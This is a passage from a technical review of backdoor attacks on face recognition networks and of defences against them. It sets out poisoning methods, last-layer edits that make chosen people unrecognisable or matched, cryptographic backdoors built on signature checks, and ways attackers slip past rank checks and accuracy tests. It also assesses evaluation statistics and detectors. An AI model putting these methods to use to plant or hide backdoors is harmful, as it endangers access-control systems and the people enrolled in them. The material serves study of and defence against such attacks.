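The researchers trained copies of FaceNet on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of about 494,000 photographs of 10,575 people. For each copy, they picked a random attacker and victim from the collection. They duplicated the attacker's training photographs, digitally added a trigger to the duplicates and labelled them with the victim's name. They kept the originals in the training set under the attacker's name. The network therefore had to recognise both people normally and mistake the attacker for the victim only when the trigger was present.

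They trained with ArcFace, one of the large-margin losses, on 70% of each person's photographs and kept the rest for testing. They then calculated four figures for each network:

- overall accuracy on the ordinary test photographs
- the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's photographs with the trigger that the network labelled as the victim
- accuracy on the attacker's photographs without the trigger
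- accuracy on the victim's photographs

They usually counted a backdoor as successful only if all four figures reached 80%. *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Unnervik, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the same work, calls this threshold arbitrary. The table gives the averages and spread across all the trained networks, including those that failed.

| Measure | Large trigger | Small trigger |
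|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 84.4% ± 1.1 | 84.4% ± 2.2 |
| Attack success rate | 98.7% ± 4.5 | 39.4% ± 43.2 |
| Accuracy on the attacker without the trigger | 92.5% ± 6.8 | 90.8% ± 9.0 |
| Accuracy on the victim | 89.0% ± 4.8 | 83.5% ± 15.2 |

A clean FaceNet scored about 86% overall. Overall accuracy was the same with both triggers, but accuracy on the victim was more than five points lower with the small trigger and varied three times as much between networks. The 43-point spread in attack success rate suggests that the small trigger worked well in some networks and hardly at all in others. Twenty-three networks with the large trigger and six with the small one met the required standard.

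All four figures come from a closed-set task in which the network picks one of 10,575 names. The researchers later used the networks as open-set extractors, but these figures do not measure how often a door system with a fixed threshold would accept the attacker.

Many studies report only the first two measures. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), for example, reports an attack success rate of 99.2% and a clean accuracy of 98.3%. Unnervik and colleagues added the other two because some of their networks scored well on the first two but could no longer recognise the attacker or the victim. They did not publish the figures for those networks, so it is unclear how common the problem was. According to the thesis, some networks alternated during training between a high attack success rate and high accuracy on the two people. A small trigger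 makes this conflict worse, because two nearly identical pictures of the attacker have to produce very different embeddings.

For the thesis, Unnervik also trained 240 networks, one for every combination of attacker and victim among 16 people. Only 94 of them, or 39%, met the threshold on all four measures. Each person was the victim in 15 networks. For each of three people, 11 of the 15 attacks succeeded, and for two others none did. An evaluator who tests a single pair could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate how dangerous the method is.

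### Why the average barely moves

Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = (1 − *q*) × non-victim accuracy + *q* × victim accuracy

Here *q* is the victim's share of the test photographs. In a test with the same number of photographs of each of 1,000 people, *q* is 0.001. Suppose a model recognises everyone 99% of the time, until a backdoor makes it fail on every photograph of the victim. Overall accuracy falls by only about 0.1 percentage point, to 0.999 × 99% + 0.001 × 0% = 98.9%, even though the victim can no longer get in.

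If a network stopped recognising a victim whom it used to recognise 89% of the time, its overall accuracy across a collection of 10,575 people would fall by less than 0.01 percentage point. Overall accuracy varied by more than 100 times that amount among networks with the same large trigger. Unnervik likewise writes in the thesis that the loss of one person in ten thousand could be mistaken for noise. The network's accuracy on the attacker can also collapse without noticeably changing the overall figure.

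Even a visible drop in accuracy does not show who is affected. The fall from about 86% to 84.4% could mean that the network became slightly worse for everybody or that it failed completely on nearly 200 people.

### A results table for a fixed threshold

For an open-set system, the evaluator has to count accepted comparisons instead of correct names. The evaluator should set the threshold beforehand, for example at an FMR of 0.1% on ordinary pairs, and keep it the same for every group. The next table uses invented figures for a one-to-one backdoor. Each cell gives the share of samples accepted without the trigger, then with it.

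| Person at the camera | Template | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-victims | Their own | 98%, 95% | 98%, 94% |
| Non-victims | The victim's | 0.1%, 1% | 0.1%, 2% |
| The attacker | The attacker's own | 98%, 95% | 97%, 3% |
| The attacker | The victim's | 0%, 1% | 0%, 96% |
| The victim | The victim's own | 98%, 95% | 70%, 66% |

An ordinary accuracy test on non-victims would find 98% and 0.1% with either model. The backdoor shows up when the attacker claims to be the victim, as the impostor acceptance rate rises from 0% to 96% with the trigger. The backdoored model also rejects the victim 30% of the time, as the last row shows. If the backdoor worked for everybody, non-victims with the trigger would also match the victim's template.

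For attacks that rely on an insider, the table needs one more row, which compares people with the trigger against a template that also contains it. The two models may score on different scales, so each needs its own threshold, chosen to give the same FMR.

### The same trigger on a clean model

The clean-model column is necessary because a shared pattern can make any network rate two faces as similar, as the whole-face pattern did in the pipeline tests. Without that column, a reader would attribute all the matches to the backdoor.

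The clearest demonstration comes from text classifiers. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks that rewrite a sentence in a particular style, which serves as the trigger. On film reviews rewritten in the style of the Bible, a poisoned classifier chose the attacker's category 94.7% of the time, but a clean one did so 80.0% of the time. With an older kind of attack, which adds a fixed piece of text, the rates were 100% and 8.9%. The researchers found that rewriting had made some sentences unlike anything in the training data. It had also changed the meaning of others, so the attacker's category was sometimes correct.

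Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two success rates, which is 14.7 points for the biblical style. It is better to report both rates, because a rise from 0% to 15% and a rise from 80% to 95% give the same difference but would mean very different things for the security of a door. The proposed formula also takes the absolute value, so a poisoned model with a lower success rate than the clean one would still get a positive score.

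A backdoored model also needs a test without the trigger. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, studied a network that sorted faces into age ranges and had a backdoor for the range from birth to two years. It chose that range for just under 85% of pictures with the trigger, but also for at least 40% when the trigger was completely covered, so almost half of the backdoor's apparent success did not depend on the trigger. The original network was right only about 55% of the time, and after poisoning nearly all the errors went to the attacker's chosen range.

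### How other studies divide people into groups

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) deals with such errors by counting success only on samples that the backdoored model classifies correctly without the trigger. This excludes mistakes the model makes anyway, but not those the trigger would also cause in a clean model.

*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) leaves out samples that already belong to the target category, because correct recognition of the target would otherwise count as a successful attack. Wenger and colleagues report an attack success rate of about 10% for clean networks and photographs without a trigger, presumably because one of their ten volunteers was always the target. They average over all ten targets, which makes their results depend less on the choice of victim.

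*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2020; not the Li group that studied ultrasound), had already measured accuracy separately for the victim, although Unnervik and colleagues cite it as a contrast and present this measurement as a departure from earlier work. Li, Wang and colleagues used special lighting to add coloured stripes to the victim's enrolment pictures. The attacker later tried to pass as the victim under similar lighting. In closed-set tests, the researchers retrained a classifier on the striped pictures and reported three rates, averaged over ten randomly chosen victims.

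| Collection | Non-victim accuracy | Victim accuracy | Attack success within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 94.4% | 97.5% | 88.6% |
| YouTube Faces | 98.5% | 100% | 86.0% |

Accuracy on the attacker's own identity can be measured only when the attacker is one of the people the classifier is trained to recognise. This was the case in the work at Idiap, where the extra measure was useful. The template-poisoning study by Lovisotto and colleagues also distinguished between the attacker, the victim and other users.

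Li and colleagues then tested face verification without retraining, at a threshold set for a false accept rate of 0.1% on clean pairs. One commercial service accepted the victim 84.4% of the time and the attacker 85.2% of the time within three attempts. The extractor was clean, so the shared stripes alone produced this result. Attacks of this kind, including FIBA, work on a clean model, so a clean-model test measures the attack itself. The useful comparison is with the same people when neither picture contains the pattern.

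Counting three attempts as one success if any of them works also raises the success rate. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in three attempts 49% of the time.

### Images, pairs and people

In one of the FIBA tests with printed patterns, 24 of 25 pairs of attacker and insider succeeded. The usual textbook interval for a share *p* of *n* trials is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it would run from 88% to 104%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better for small samples and for rates close to 0% or 100%:

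(*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.96 and *n* = 25, the result is about 80% to 99%.

Both formulas assume that trials are independent, but face comparisons often are not. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, simulated tests with 50 people and five photographs of each. Each test has more than 30,000 comparisons between different people, but every person appears in 1,225 of them, so one unusual face can affect many results. Confidence intervals that ignored this dependence were too narrow, and they became less reliable as more people were added with the same number of photographs each.

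Fogliato and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval in which an effective number of comparisons replaces *n*. The evaluator estimates this number from how much the results vary between people. For false matches, their formula sets it to at least half the number of people. The FIBA test involved ten people, so the worst case would be an effective number of five, which would give an interval from 52% to nearly 100%.

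Counting images instead of people can change the confidence interval even when the success rate stays the same. Suppose an evaluator photographs ten attackers 100 times each, and the attack always works for nine of them and never for the tenth. Counting images gives 900 successes out of 1,000, with an interval of 88% to 92%, while counting people gives nine out of ten, with an interval of 60% to 98%. The interval based on people is the right one for predicting whether the attack would work for a new attacker. Li and colleagues tested ten pairs formed from five people with real lighting and reported success rates from 10% to 40%. Even if the pairs were independent, the intervals for one success in ten (2% to 40%) and four in ten (17% to 69%) would overlap.

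The 80% threshold has the same weakness. An average person in CASIA-WebFace has about 47 photographs, which leaves 14 for testing. The network has to recognise at least 12 of them to meet the threshold, but a score of 12 out of 14 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 60% to 96%.

In the thesis, 62% of attacks on Black victims met the threshold, compared with 25% on white victims. This is weak evidence that ethnicity had any effect. Each figure covers 60 networks but only four victims, and the large number of networks does not make up for having so few people. Unnervik also judged ethnicity from appearance, and the four Black people had far more photographs than average.

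### Comparing the embeddings of two models

An evaluator has to know the attacker, the victim and the trigger to fill in the results table, but operators usually know none of them. Unnervik and colleagues developed model pairing, which needs none of this information and works while the system is in use. The system passes every picture through two face networks and checks whether they produce matching embeddings.

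Different networks arrange their embeddings differently, so the system first has to translate one into the other's terms:

translated embedding = *W* × *e* + *c*

Here *e* is the embedding from one network, *W* is a grid of numbers and *c* is a list of numbers. The researchers learned *W* and *c* from unlabelled pictures in FFHQ, a collection of about 70,000 faces, by making the translated embeddings match the other network's as closely as possible. About 13,000 pictures were enough, and the training took seconds on an ordinary graphics card.

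Suppose the first network gives (0, 4) for Ben and (4, 0) for Clara, while the second gives (4, 0) for Ben and (0, 4) for Clara. The translation swaps the two entries. For an ordinary picture of Ben, it turns the second network's (4, 0) into (0, 4), and the similarity to the first network's embedding is 1. If the second network has a backdoor that turns Ben into Clara, it gives (0, 4) for a picture of Ben with the trigger, which the translation turns into (4, 0). The first network still gives (0, 4), so the similarity falls to 0 and the system raises an alarm.

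The researchers combined clean and backdoored FaceNets with each other and with InsightFace, a ready-made network trained on different data. They set the alarm threshold so that 0.1%, 1% or 5% of ordinary pictures would trigger a false alarm. The middle column covers ten combinations of networks and triggers.

| False alarms on ordinary pictures | Triggered pictures missed, average and range | Triggered pictures that raised an alarm when both networks were clean |
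|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59%, 14% to 91% | 0% |
| 1% | 22%, 1% to 49% | 0% to 4% |
| 5% | 4%, 0% to 13% | 13% to 31% |

A door with 1,000 logins a day would produce about ten false alarms at the middle setting and 50 at the most sensitive one. The last column again uses the clean model as a control. At the most sensitive setting, up to 31% of triggered pictures raised an alarm even though there was no backdoor. The triggered pictures came from CASIA-WebFace and the ordinary ones from FFHQ, so the difference between the collections, rather than the trigger, may explain part of the higher alarm rate.

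A missed picture may still fail to pass as the victim. The researchers suspect that imperfect backdoors weakened their results, because a trigger that moves the attacker's embedding only part of the way to the victim's causes less disagreement between the networks. If so, a stronger backdoor would be easier to catch. They did not report how many missed pictures would have passed as the victim at a fixed threshold, which an operator would need to know.

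The check does not require either network to be clean, as long as they do not share a backdoor. When the two FaceNets had different backdoors, the check missed 31% of pictures with the large trigger and 12% of those with the small one at the middle setting. At the most sensitive setting, it missed 2% and 4%. It would fail if both backdoors used the same people and trigger. Unnervik and colleagues consider this hard for an attacker to arrange, because the networks can come from different suppliers. But two suppliers who train on the same poisoned public collection could unknowingly pass on the same backdoor, so the second network needs separate training data as well as a separate supplier.

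An alarm also does not identify which network has the backdoor, so the operator has to take both out of service unless there is already good reason to trust one of them.

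## Why clean test accuracy does not exclude a backdoor

Developers and customers usually judge a face model by its accuracy on a public collection such as LFW. A high score is good evidence that the model recognises ordinary people in ordinary pictures, but only weak evidence that it has no backdoor. The argument has four steps:

1. A test estimates how a model behaves on inputs like those in the test.
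2. Triggers, and the people an attacker has chosen, are almost absent from test collections.
3. A large network can do its normal task well and still treat a few inputs differently.
4. A clean model and a backdoored one can therefore get the same score.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model on applications it has held back, but these checks miss odd behaviour on rare inputs. The company could make the model approve any application in which the last digits of the requested amount follow a secret rule, then sell that rule to applicants.

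Experiments suggest that a network can learn both the task and the exception. The error curves of the poisoned face extractors hardly changed, and attacks that edit a model's weights provide more evidence.

A developer also tests the extractor before most people enrol, so the result cannot reveal a template that somebody poisons a year later. In FIBA and in the attacks on template updates, the extractor was clean and would have passed any accuracy test. Public test collections contain different people from those the system will serve, so a test on celebrities could not reveal the latent backdoor aimed at Clara.

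### Thirty thousand comparisons without an error

Suppose a model makes no errors in 30,000 independent comparisons. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^30,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit for *n* trials without an error is about 3/*n*.

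The limit of 1 error in 10,000 applies only to the kind of input the tester used. Suppose one ordinary picture in a million contains the trigger, and the model gets every such picture wrong. The backdoor then adds one error per million pictures, far below the limit. A test with 30,000 pictures has only a 3% chance of including the trigger, and the tester would need about three million pictures to raise that chance to 95%. An attacker at the door shows the camera the trigger on every attempt, so the model gets all of those pictures wrong.

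Even for ordinary pictures, the limit is often too optimistic, because comparisons that share people are not independent. In the worst case under Fogliato and colleagues' method, 30,000 comparisons among 50 people count as only 25 independent trials, so a perfect score would rule out only error rates above about 11%.

### How little a good score changes the odds

Suppose 1% of the models a company might download have a backdoor, and 99% of clean models and 95% of backdoored ones pass the company's accuracy test. These figures are invented, but a small gap between the two pass rates fits many of the attacks described so far.

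Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and 9,900 are clean. The test passes 95 of the backdoored models and 9,801 of the clean ones. Among the models that pass, the share with a backdoor is

95 / (95 + 9,801) = 0.96%

The company started with a 1% probability of a backdoor, and passing the clean test barely changed it. If the company had started with 10%, a pass would have reduced that to 9.6%.

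More tests of the same kind add little. Passing ten independent tests with these pass rates would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 0.66%. In practice, the results would not be independent, because a backdoored model that does well on one collection of ordinary faces will probably do well on the next.

A useful test has to fail many more of the backdoored models. A pass would lower the probability of a backdoor to 0.51% if half of the backdoored models passed, and to 0.10% if one in ten did.

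### Making one person unrecognisable

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) give the clearest demonstration that accuracy can stay high, with an attack that uses no poisoned data or trigger. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, they changed only the last layer of a trained face extractor, calculating the new weights directly from photographs of chosen people without further training. The edited model failed on those people's ordinary photographs and worked almost normally for everyone else.

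In an invented example, two photographs of Clara have the embeddings (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Nearly all of that similarity comes from the large first entry. If the attacker edits the last layer so that the first entry is always 0, the embeddings become (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their similarity falls to 0. Two photographs of Ben with the embeddings (1, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 1) also start at 0.99, but the same edit raises their similarity slightly, to 0.995, because Ben's large entry is the second one.

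In a real network, the embeddings of Clara's photographs cluster around a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the attacker removes that direction. Other people's embeddings are nearly at right angles to it, so removing it changes them very little.

A similar edit makes two people match. If Ana's embedding is (4, 0, 0) and Ben's is (0, 4, 0), removing the direction in which they differ turns both into (2, 2, 0). Clara's embedding, (0, 0, 4), does not change.

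The researchers tested the edits on FaceNet, using photographs that they had not used to calculate the new weights. In the first version of the paper, which Zehavi and Shamir published in January 2023, they made ten celebrities unrecognisable, one at a time. The edited models failed to match two photographs of the same celebrity between 96.97% and 98.29% of the time. The revised version of June 2024 reports nearly the same rates, along with these results for other people on LFW:

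| Edit | Attack success | Accuracy on other people |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.35% |
| One celebrity made unrecognisable | 97.0% to 98.3% | 99.25% to 99.38% |
| All ten made unrecognisable in one model | 96.4% to 97.8% | 98.87% |
| Two celebrities made to match | 98.1% to 98.5% | 99.23% to 99.33% |

In a test with 6,000 pairs, a fall from 99.35% to 99.25% means six more errors. Chance can move such a score by about 0.2 percentage points in either direction, so an operator could not distinguish this model from a clean one by its score. Three of the ten edited models scored at least as well as the original.

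Making two people match was less reliable. The success rate for randomly chosen pairs was 94.8% on LFW, but only 67.5% with another version of FaceNet and a test collection of look-alikes, which required a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold hinders this attack but helps the other one, because it makes two photographs of one person even less likely to match.

The attacker needs access to the model file, so this is not data poisoning. An attacker could download a popular model, edit it and publish the result as a fine-tuned version. A customer who compared it with the original would find that only the last layer had changed, as in much legitimate fine-tuning. The experiment shows that weights with this behaviour exist, but not that training on poisoned data would produce them.

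Training can also produce such weights. In *Damnatio Memoriae*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned face extractors to stop recognising chosen people, as a way to respect requests to be forgotten. Deleting a person's photographs and retraining does not achieve this, because an open-set extractor can also recognise people who were not in its training data. They instead trained the networks to spread each chosen person's embeddings apart while preserving recognition of everybody else, which made the chosen people nearly unidentifiable. An attacker who controls fine-tuning could use the same method without anybody's consent.

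### Models that resist the edit, and a way to detect it

Some face models are harder to edit in this way. In *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found that the embeddings of several leading models lie close to a lower-dimensional space, which weakens both of Zehavi and colleagues' attacks. But they also describe how an attacker can get around this property, and they call it a "weak defense" in the paper's full title.

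A customer could also check the rank of the last layer's weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the layer's output can take. Ordinary training almost always leaves the rank at its maximum, while removing a direction lowers it. The revised version of the paper proposes this check, but also shows how an attacker can restore the rank without losing the backdoor.

In *WIP*, a report on work in progress, Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) look for the backdoor by comparing the network's last layer with an earlier one, which the attack leaves unchanged. Their method first measures how far apart pictures usually lie in each layer, using 64 pairs of the same person and 64 pairs of different people. For each new pair, it calculates from each layer the probability that the pictures show different people. If the two probabilities differ greatly, the system raises an alarm.

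The researchers tested this on 1,000 models in which they had merged two people and 1,000 in which they had made four people unrecognisable. While wrongly flagging 0.1% of ordinary pairs, the method caught 95.6% of the merged pairs and 92.0% of the pairs from unrecognisable people. It needs no clean copy of the model and adds little computation.

That false-alarm rate is low for a system that checks one claimed identity, but not for one that searches a database. A search through 1,000 templates makes 1,000 comparisons, so it would produce about one false alarm on average. The operator could check only pairs the system accepts, but would then miss anyone the attacker had made unrecognisable, because the system rejects that person's pairs.

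Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if the attacker also changed the earlier layers, and that it works less well when the merged people look alike. It also cannot raise an alarm until an affected person appears in front of the camera, so a customer cannot use it to check a model before deployment.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these attacks leave some trace that a better test might find, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical test can detect certain other backdoors. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input.

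Their first theorem is that, if one-way functions exist, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to the result of any training procedure. Undetectable here means that a tester cannot find the backdoor by submitting inputs and seeing the outputs, without looking inside the model. A one-way function is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.

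The proof uses digital signatures. A digital signature is a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a signature check to the model, which treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly like the original model. To use the backdoor, the attacker slightly changes an input so that it contains a valid signature.

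Suppose each message has one valid signature of 256 bits. A random input then activates the backdoor with a probability of 1 in 2^256, or roughly 1 in 10^77. The clean and backdoored models would give the same answers on a test of 30,000 pictures, or even 30 billion. Choosing the test pictures more cleverly would not help, because finding a single input on which the models differ amounts to forging a signature. Seeing someone else use the backdoor would not help the tester activate it on a new input.

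Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build the network so that further training does not change it. A customer could not remove the backdoor from such a network by ordinary fine-tuning.

For face recognition, the main practical limit is that the attacker has to control the exact digital input. This is plausible when a customer uploads a picture, but camera noise would probably scramble a signature hidden in the pixels of a printed photo. A backdoor with error correction could tolerate some noise.

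A tester who could read the model's weights might notice the signature check, so the researchers proved a second theorem for a tester who has the complete network and all its training data. It covers a simpler model called random Fourier features, which has one hidden layer with random weights. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Recent encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers rely on closely related assumptions.

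*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the guarantee against a tester with full access covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas modern face extractors have many trained layers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) describe another weakness in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In the model with random Fourier features, somebody without the secret key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the attacker's do, so the hidden backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

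Bogdanov and colleagues extend the result to some deep networks. Their attacker holds a secret pattern that changes a picture considerably but leaves the network's output almost the same, so in an embedding model two very different inputs match. Nobody without the secret can efficiently find such a pair, and even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored network from a clean one. The two networks' accuracy can differ only by a small margin, which shrinks the more the first layer compresses its input.

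The proof requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and limits on how much the other layers can stretch or shrink differences. It does not cover ordinary face extractors, because their first layer is trained. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies related ideas to modern networks, but does not fully prove that the backdoors are undetectable.

### Why the theorem does not cover poisoned data

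In all these proofs, the attacker trains or builds the model, and so can insert a signature check or choose the random numbers. An attacker who can only add photographs to a training set can do neither, because the developer runs an honest training procedure and the network has to learn the backdoor from examples. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker could in principle try to use poisoned data, but they think such attempts would probably be detectable, since existing methods can find statistical traces of poisoning.

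*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more formal reason. Suppose an attacker gives a false label to the training samples that satisfy a secret rule. If the network learns the rule well enough for the backdoor to work on new samples, then the rule can be learned from labelled examples, and a defender with the same number of examples could learn it by running the same training procedure. A signature check is designed so that nobody can learn to forge signatures from examples, but a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker's network.

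Kaneko tested this on four language models. One secret rule depended on a single number in a list of 16, and another combined all 16 with secret weights. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the simple rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With the complicated rule, both sides did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of the training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

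This is good news for defenders, but it doesn't make accuracy tests more useful. The defender in the proof already has inputs correctly identified as activating the backdoor, whereas an operator with a new face model normally has none. The proof is also about working out the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It covers only attacks that use false labels, so it doesn't apply to clean-label attacks that alter the pixels of correctly labelled photographs.

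### When accuracy does fall

Many of the attacks described earlier did lower accuracy. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor lowered it by more than five percentage points in one face test, and some of the extractors that Voth and colleagues trained rejected almost every genuine user. Khan and colleagues found that merging 40 pairs of people in one model reduced its accuracy on others from 99.8% to 89.8%, while making 40 people unrecognisable reduced it by about three percentage points. An accuracy test could therefore catch an attacker who is careless or attempts too much.

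A drop in clean test accuracy is therefore a warning. In the invented example, 5 of the 100 backdoored models and 99 of the 9,900 clean ones fail the test, so a model that fails has a 4.8% chance of having a backdoor. That is almost five times the original 1% and justifies a closer look, although about 19 out of 20 failures would have another cause, such as poor training data.

The absence of a drop proves much less, because an attacker who supplies a model can run the accuracy test first. Suppose only one backdoored model in five keeps its accuracy. An attacker who trains ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one that passes, assuming the results are independent, and would publish only that one. Customers are exposed to the models that attackers release, and these may pass the test much more often than backdoored models in a laboratory. Someone who only poisons data cannot choose among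 the developer's finished models, but can test the attack on a similar model first.

Published studies may also understate how much backdoors usually reduce clean accuracy, since researchers have more reason to publish an attack that preserves accuracy than one that ruins the model. If so, accuracy tests would catch more amateurish attacks than the literature suggests. But a competent attacker can copy the published methods that preserved accuracy.

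An operator without a clean copy for comparison can miss even a large drop in accuracy, as with the latent backdoor. Even an operator who has a clean copy can choose the backdoored model by comparing accuracy, since Le Roux and colleagues' poisoned ResNet50 scored slightly higher on LFW than the clean one.

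## Checks that can find what an accuracy test misses

An operator can look for a backdoor in the training data, the finished model, the enrolment records and the images the camera captures. Most published tests cover data and models, and most of those tests used closed-set classifiers. Enrolment controls are cheaper, but they are supported mainly by recommendations.

### Odd groups in the training data

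Activation clustering is a way to find poisoned photographs in a training set. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, then runs the same photographs back through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network produces just before it scores the names. For each name, the developer uses these numbers to sort the photographs filed under it into two groups. The groups should lie close together if all the photographs show the same person, and far apart if some are poisoned, because the network then uses different features to reach the same name.

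Suppose the last hidden layer at the invented company has four numbers, one for each employee's face and one for the distinctive glasses. Clara's genuine photographs give about (0, 0, 4, 0), while pictures of Ben in the glasses, labelled with her name, give (0, 4, 0, 8). The two groups are almost 10 apart, so the poisoned pictures are easy to distinguish from the genuine ones even though they all have the same label.

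A related method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the activations for one name vary most and removes the photographs that lie farthest along it.

Wenger and colleagues ran both methods on their face classifiers with sunglasses, bandanas and other worn triggers, at a poison rate of 25%. Activation clustering found an average of 41% to 54% of the poisoned pictures, depending on the object, but wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones, so the flagged pictures contained a smaller share of poisoned ones than a random selection would. Spectral signatures found 41% to 45% of the poisoned pictures. When the researchers removed the flagged pictures and retrained the network, the attack success rate fell by less than two percentage points. A small drop is unsurprising because about 80 of the roughly 140 poisoned pictures would have remained, or 16% of the data, and the same study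 found that 15% to 25% is enough for the attack to work.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the failure to the triggers. Sunglasses and bandanas resemble things in the ordinary photographs the network was trained on, so clean and poisoned pictures activate many of the same neurons. The high poison rate may also have contributed, because both methods work best when poisoned pictures are a minority of those under a name, and the target's file held about three for every genuine one. The methods might do better on a large collection with little poison.

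Both methods also need a list of names. The developer of an open-set extractor has one during training, but a customer who receives the finished extractor has neither the names nor the photographs. Only whoever trains the extractor can use early identity pruning, which removes the people a network learns too quickly.

### Asking vision-language models

A vision-language model can describe a picture in words, so a reviewer can use one to check for anything that looks out of place. *From Detection to Correction* presents TrueBiometric, a 2025 defence that runs this check with five commercial models and marks a picture as poisoned if at least three flag something suspicious.

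The researchers tested it on 100 pictures from each of two face collections. Ten of the PubFig pictures and 17 of the LFW pictures were poisoned. Each cell in the table gives the share of clean pictures wrongly flagged, then the share of poisoned pictures missed.

| Model | PubFig | LFW |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 13.3%, 20% | 20.5%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9%, 0% | 26.5%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.8%, 30% | 7.2%, 0% |
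| o4-mini-high | 1.1%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Majority of the five | 5.6%, 0% | 1.2%, 0% |

The vote caught all the poisoned pictures, though GPT-4.1 alone did slightly better because it raised no false alarms. There were so few poisoned pictures that the Wilson interval for the detection rate extends down to 72% on PubFig and 82% on LFW. The question also listed oddities to look for, including patches, unnatural makeup and accessories that seem digitally inserted. A photograph of someone wearing real sunglasses has none of these, so the method might well miss the triggers that Wenger and colleagues used.

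The check is also hard to scale. Checking the 5.8 million photographs in MS1MV2 with five models would take 29 million questions, and the false-alarm rates in the table would produce between 70,000 and 320,000 false alarms. The researchers read the models' answers and turned them into votes by hand. They also acknowledge delays, usage limits and privacy constraints, the last because an operator would be sending photographs of people's faces to outside companies.

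TrueBiometric keeps the flagged pictures and changes their pixels in small steps until a separate classifier gives each one the correct name. This worked for every poisoned picture, and clean pictures put through the same process kept their correct names, so the researchers report almost no loss of accuracy.

The 100% repair rate has limited practical value. The researchers trained the separate classifier on clean data only, and the process needs the true name of each picture, which is what a recognition system at a door has to determine. Attackers also make adversarial examples by changing pixels until a classifier gives a chosen answer, so the right answer does not prove that the trigger is gone. A better test would be to train a new network on the repaired pictures and measure the attack success rate. The changes were also not small, as the largest change to any pixel averaged 22% of the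 full brightness range on PubFig and 33% on LFW.

Some of the same researchers had published a simpler method three years earlier. In *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022), Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues trained one network to recognise poisoned pictures and added random noise to those it flagged. They added the most noise to pictures that differed most from the person's average picture. The noise was meant to hide the poison while leaving enough of the face for the recognition network to learn from.

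In a test on 1,560 LFW photographs of 12 people, the method cut the attack success rate from 100% to at most 20% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. Adding noise to all of the victim's pictures stopped the attack completely, but accuracy fell to 50% in a test with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing.

The remaining 20% may not come from the backdoor. In the same study, networks trained without poison mistook the attacker for the victim in 21% of pictures that had no trigger. The noise may therefore have removed the backdoor's entire effect, but a network that makes this many mistakes is too unreliable for access control. The detector was more than 99% accurate, but it was trained on about 100,000 pictures poisoned with the same technique it was tested on.

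### Reconstructing a trigger for each name

Neural Cleanse, which missed the latent backdoor described earlier, looks for a name that needs an unusually small pattern to attract every picture. It does not need the training data. To decide what counts as unusually small, the tester calculates a score for each name:

score = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × *D*)

Here *D* is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. A score above 2 indicates a likely backdoor if the pattern is smaller than the median. Suppose the patterns for five names have sizes of 50, 54, 47, 52 and 10. The median is 50 and *D* is 3, so the last name scores 40/4.45 = 9.0 and is flagged. If the trigger is a large pair of sunglasses and the last size is 44, the score is only 6/4.45 = 1.3 and the test misses the backdoor.

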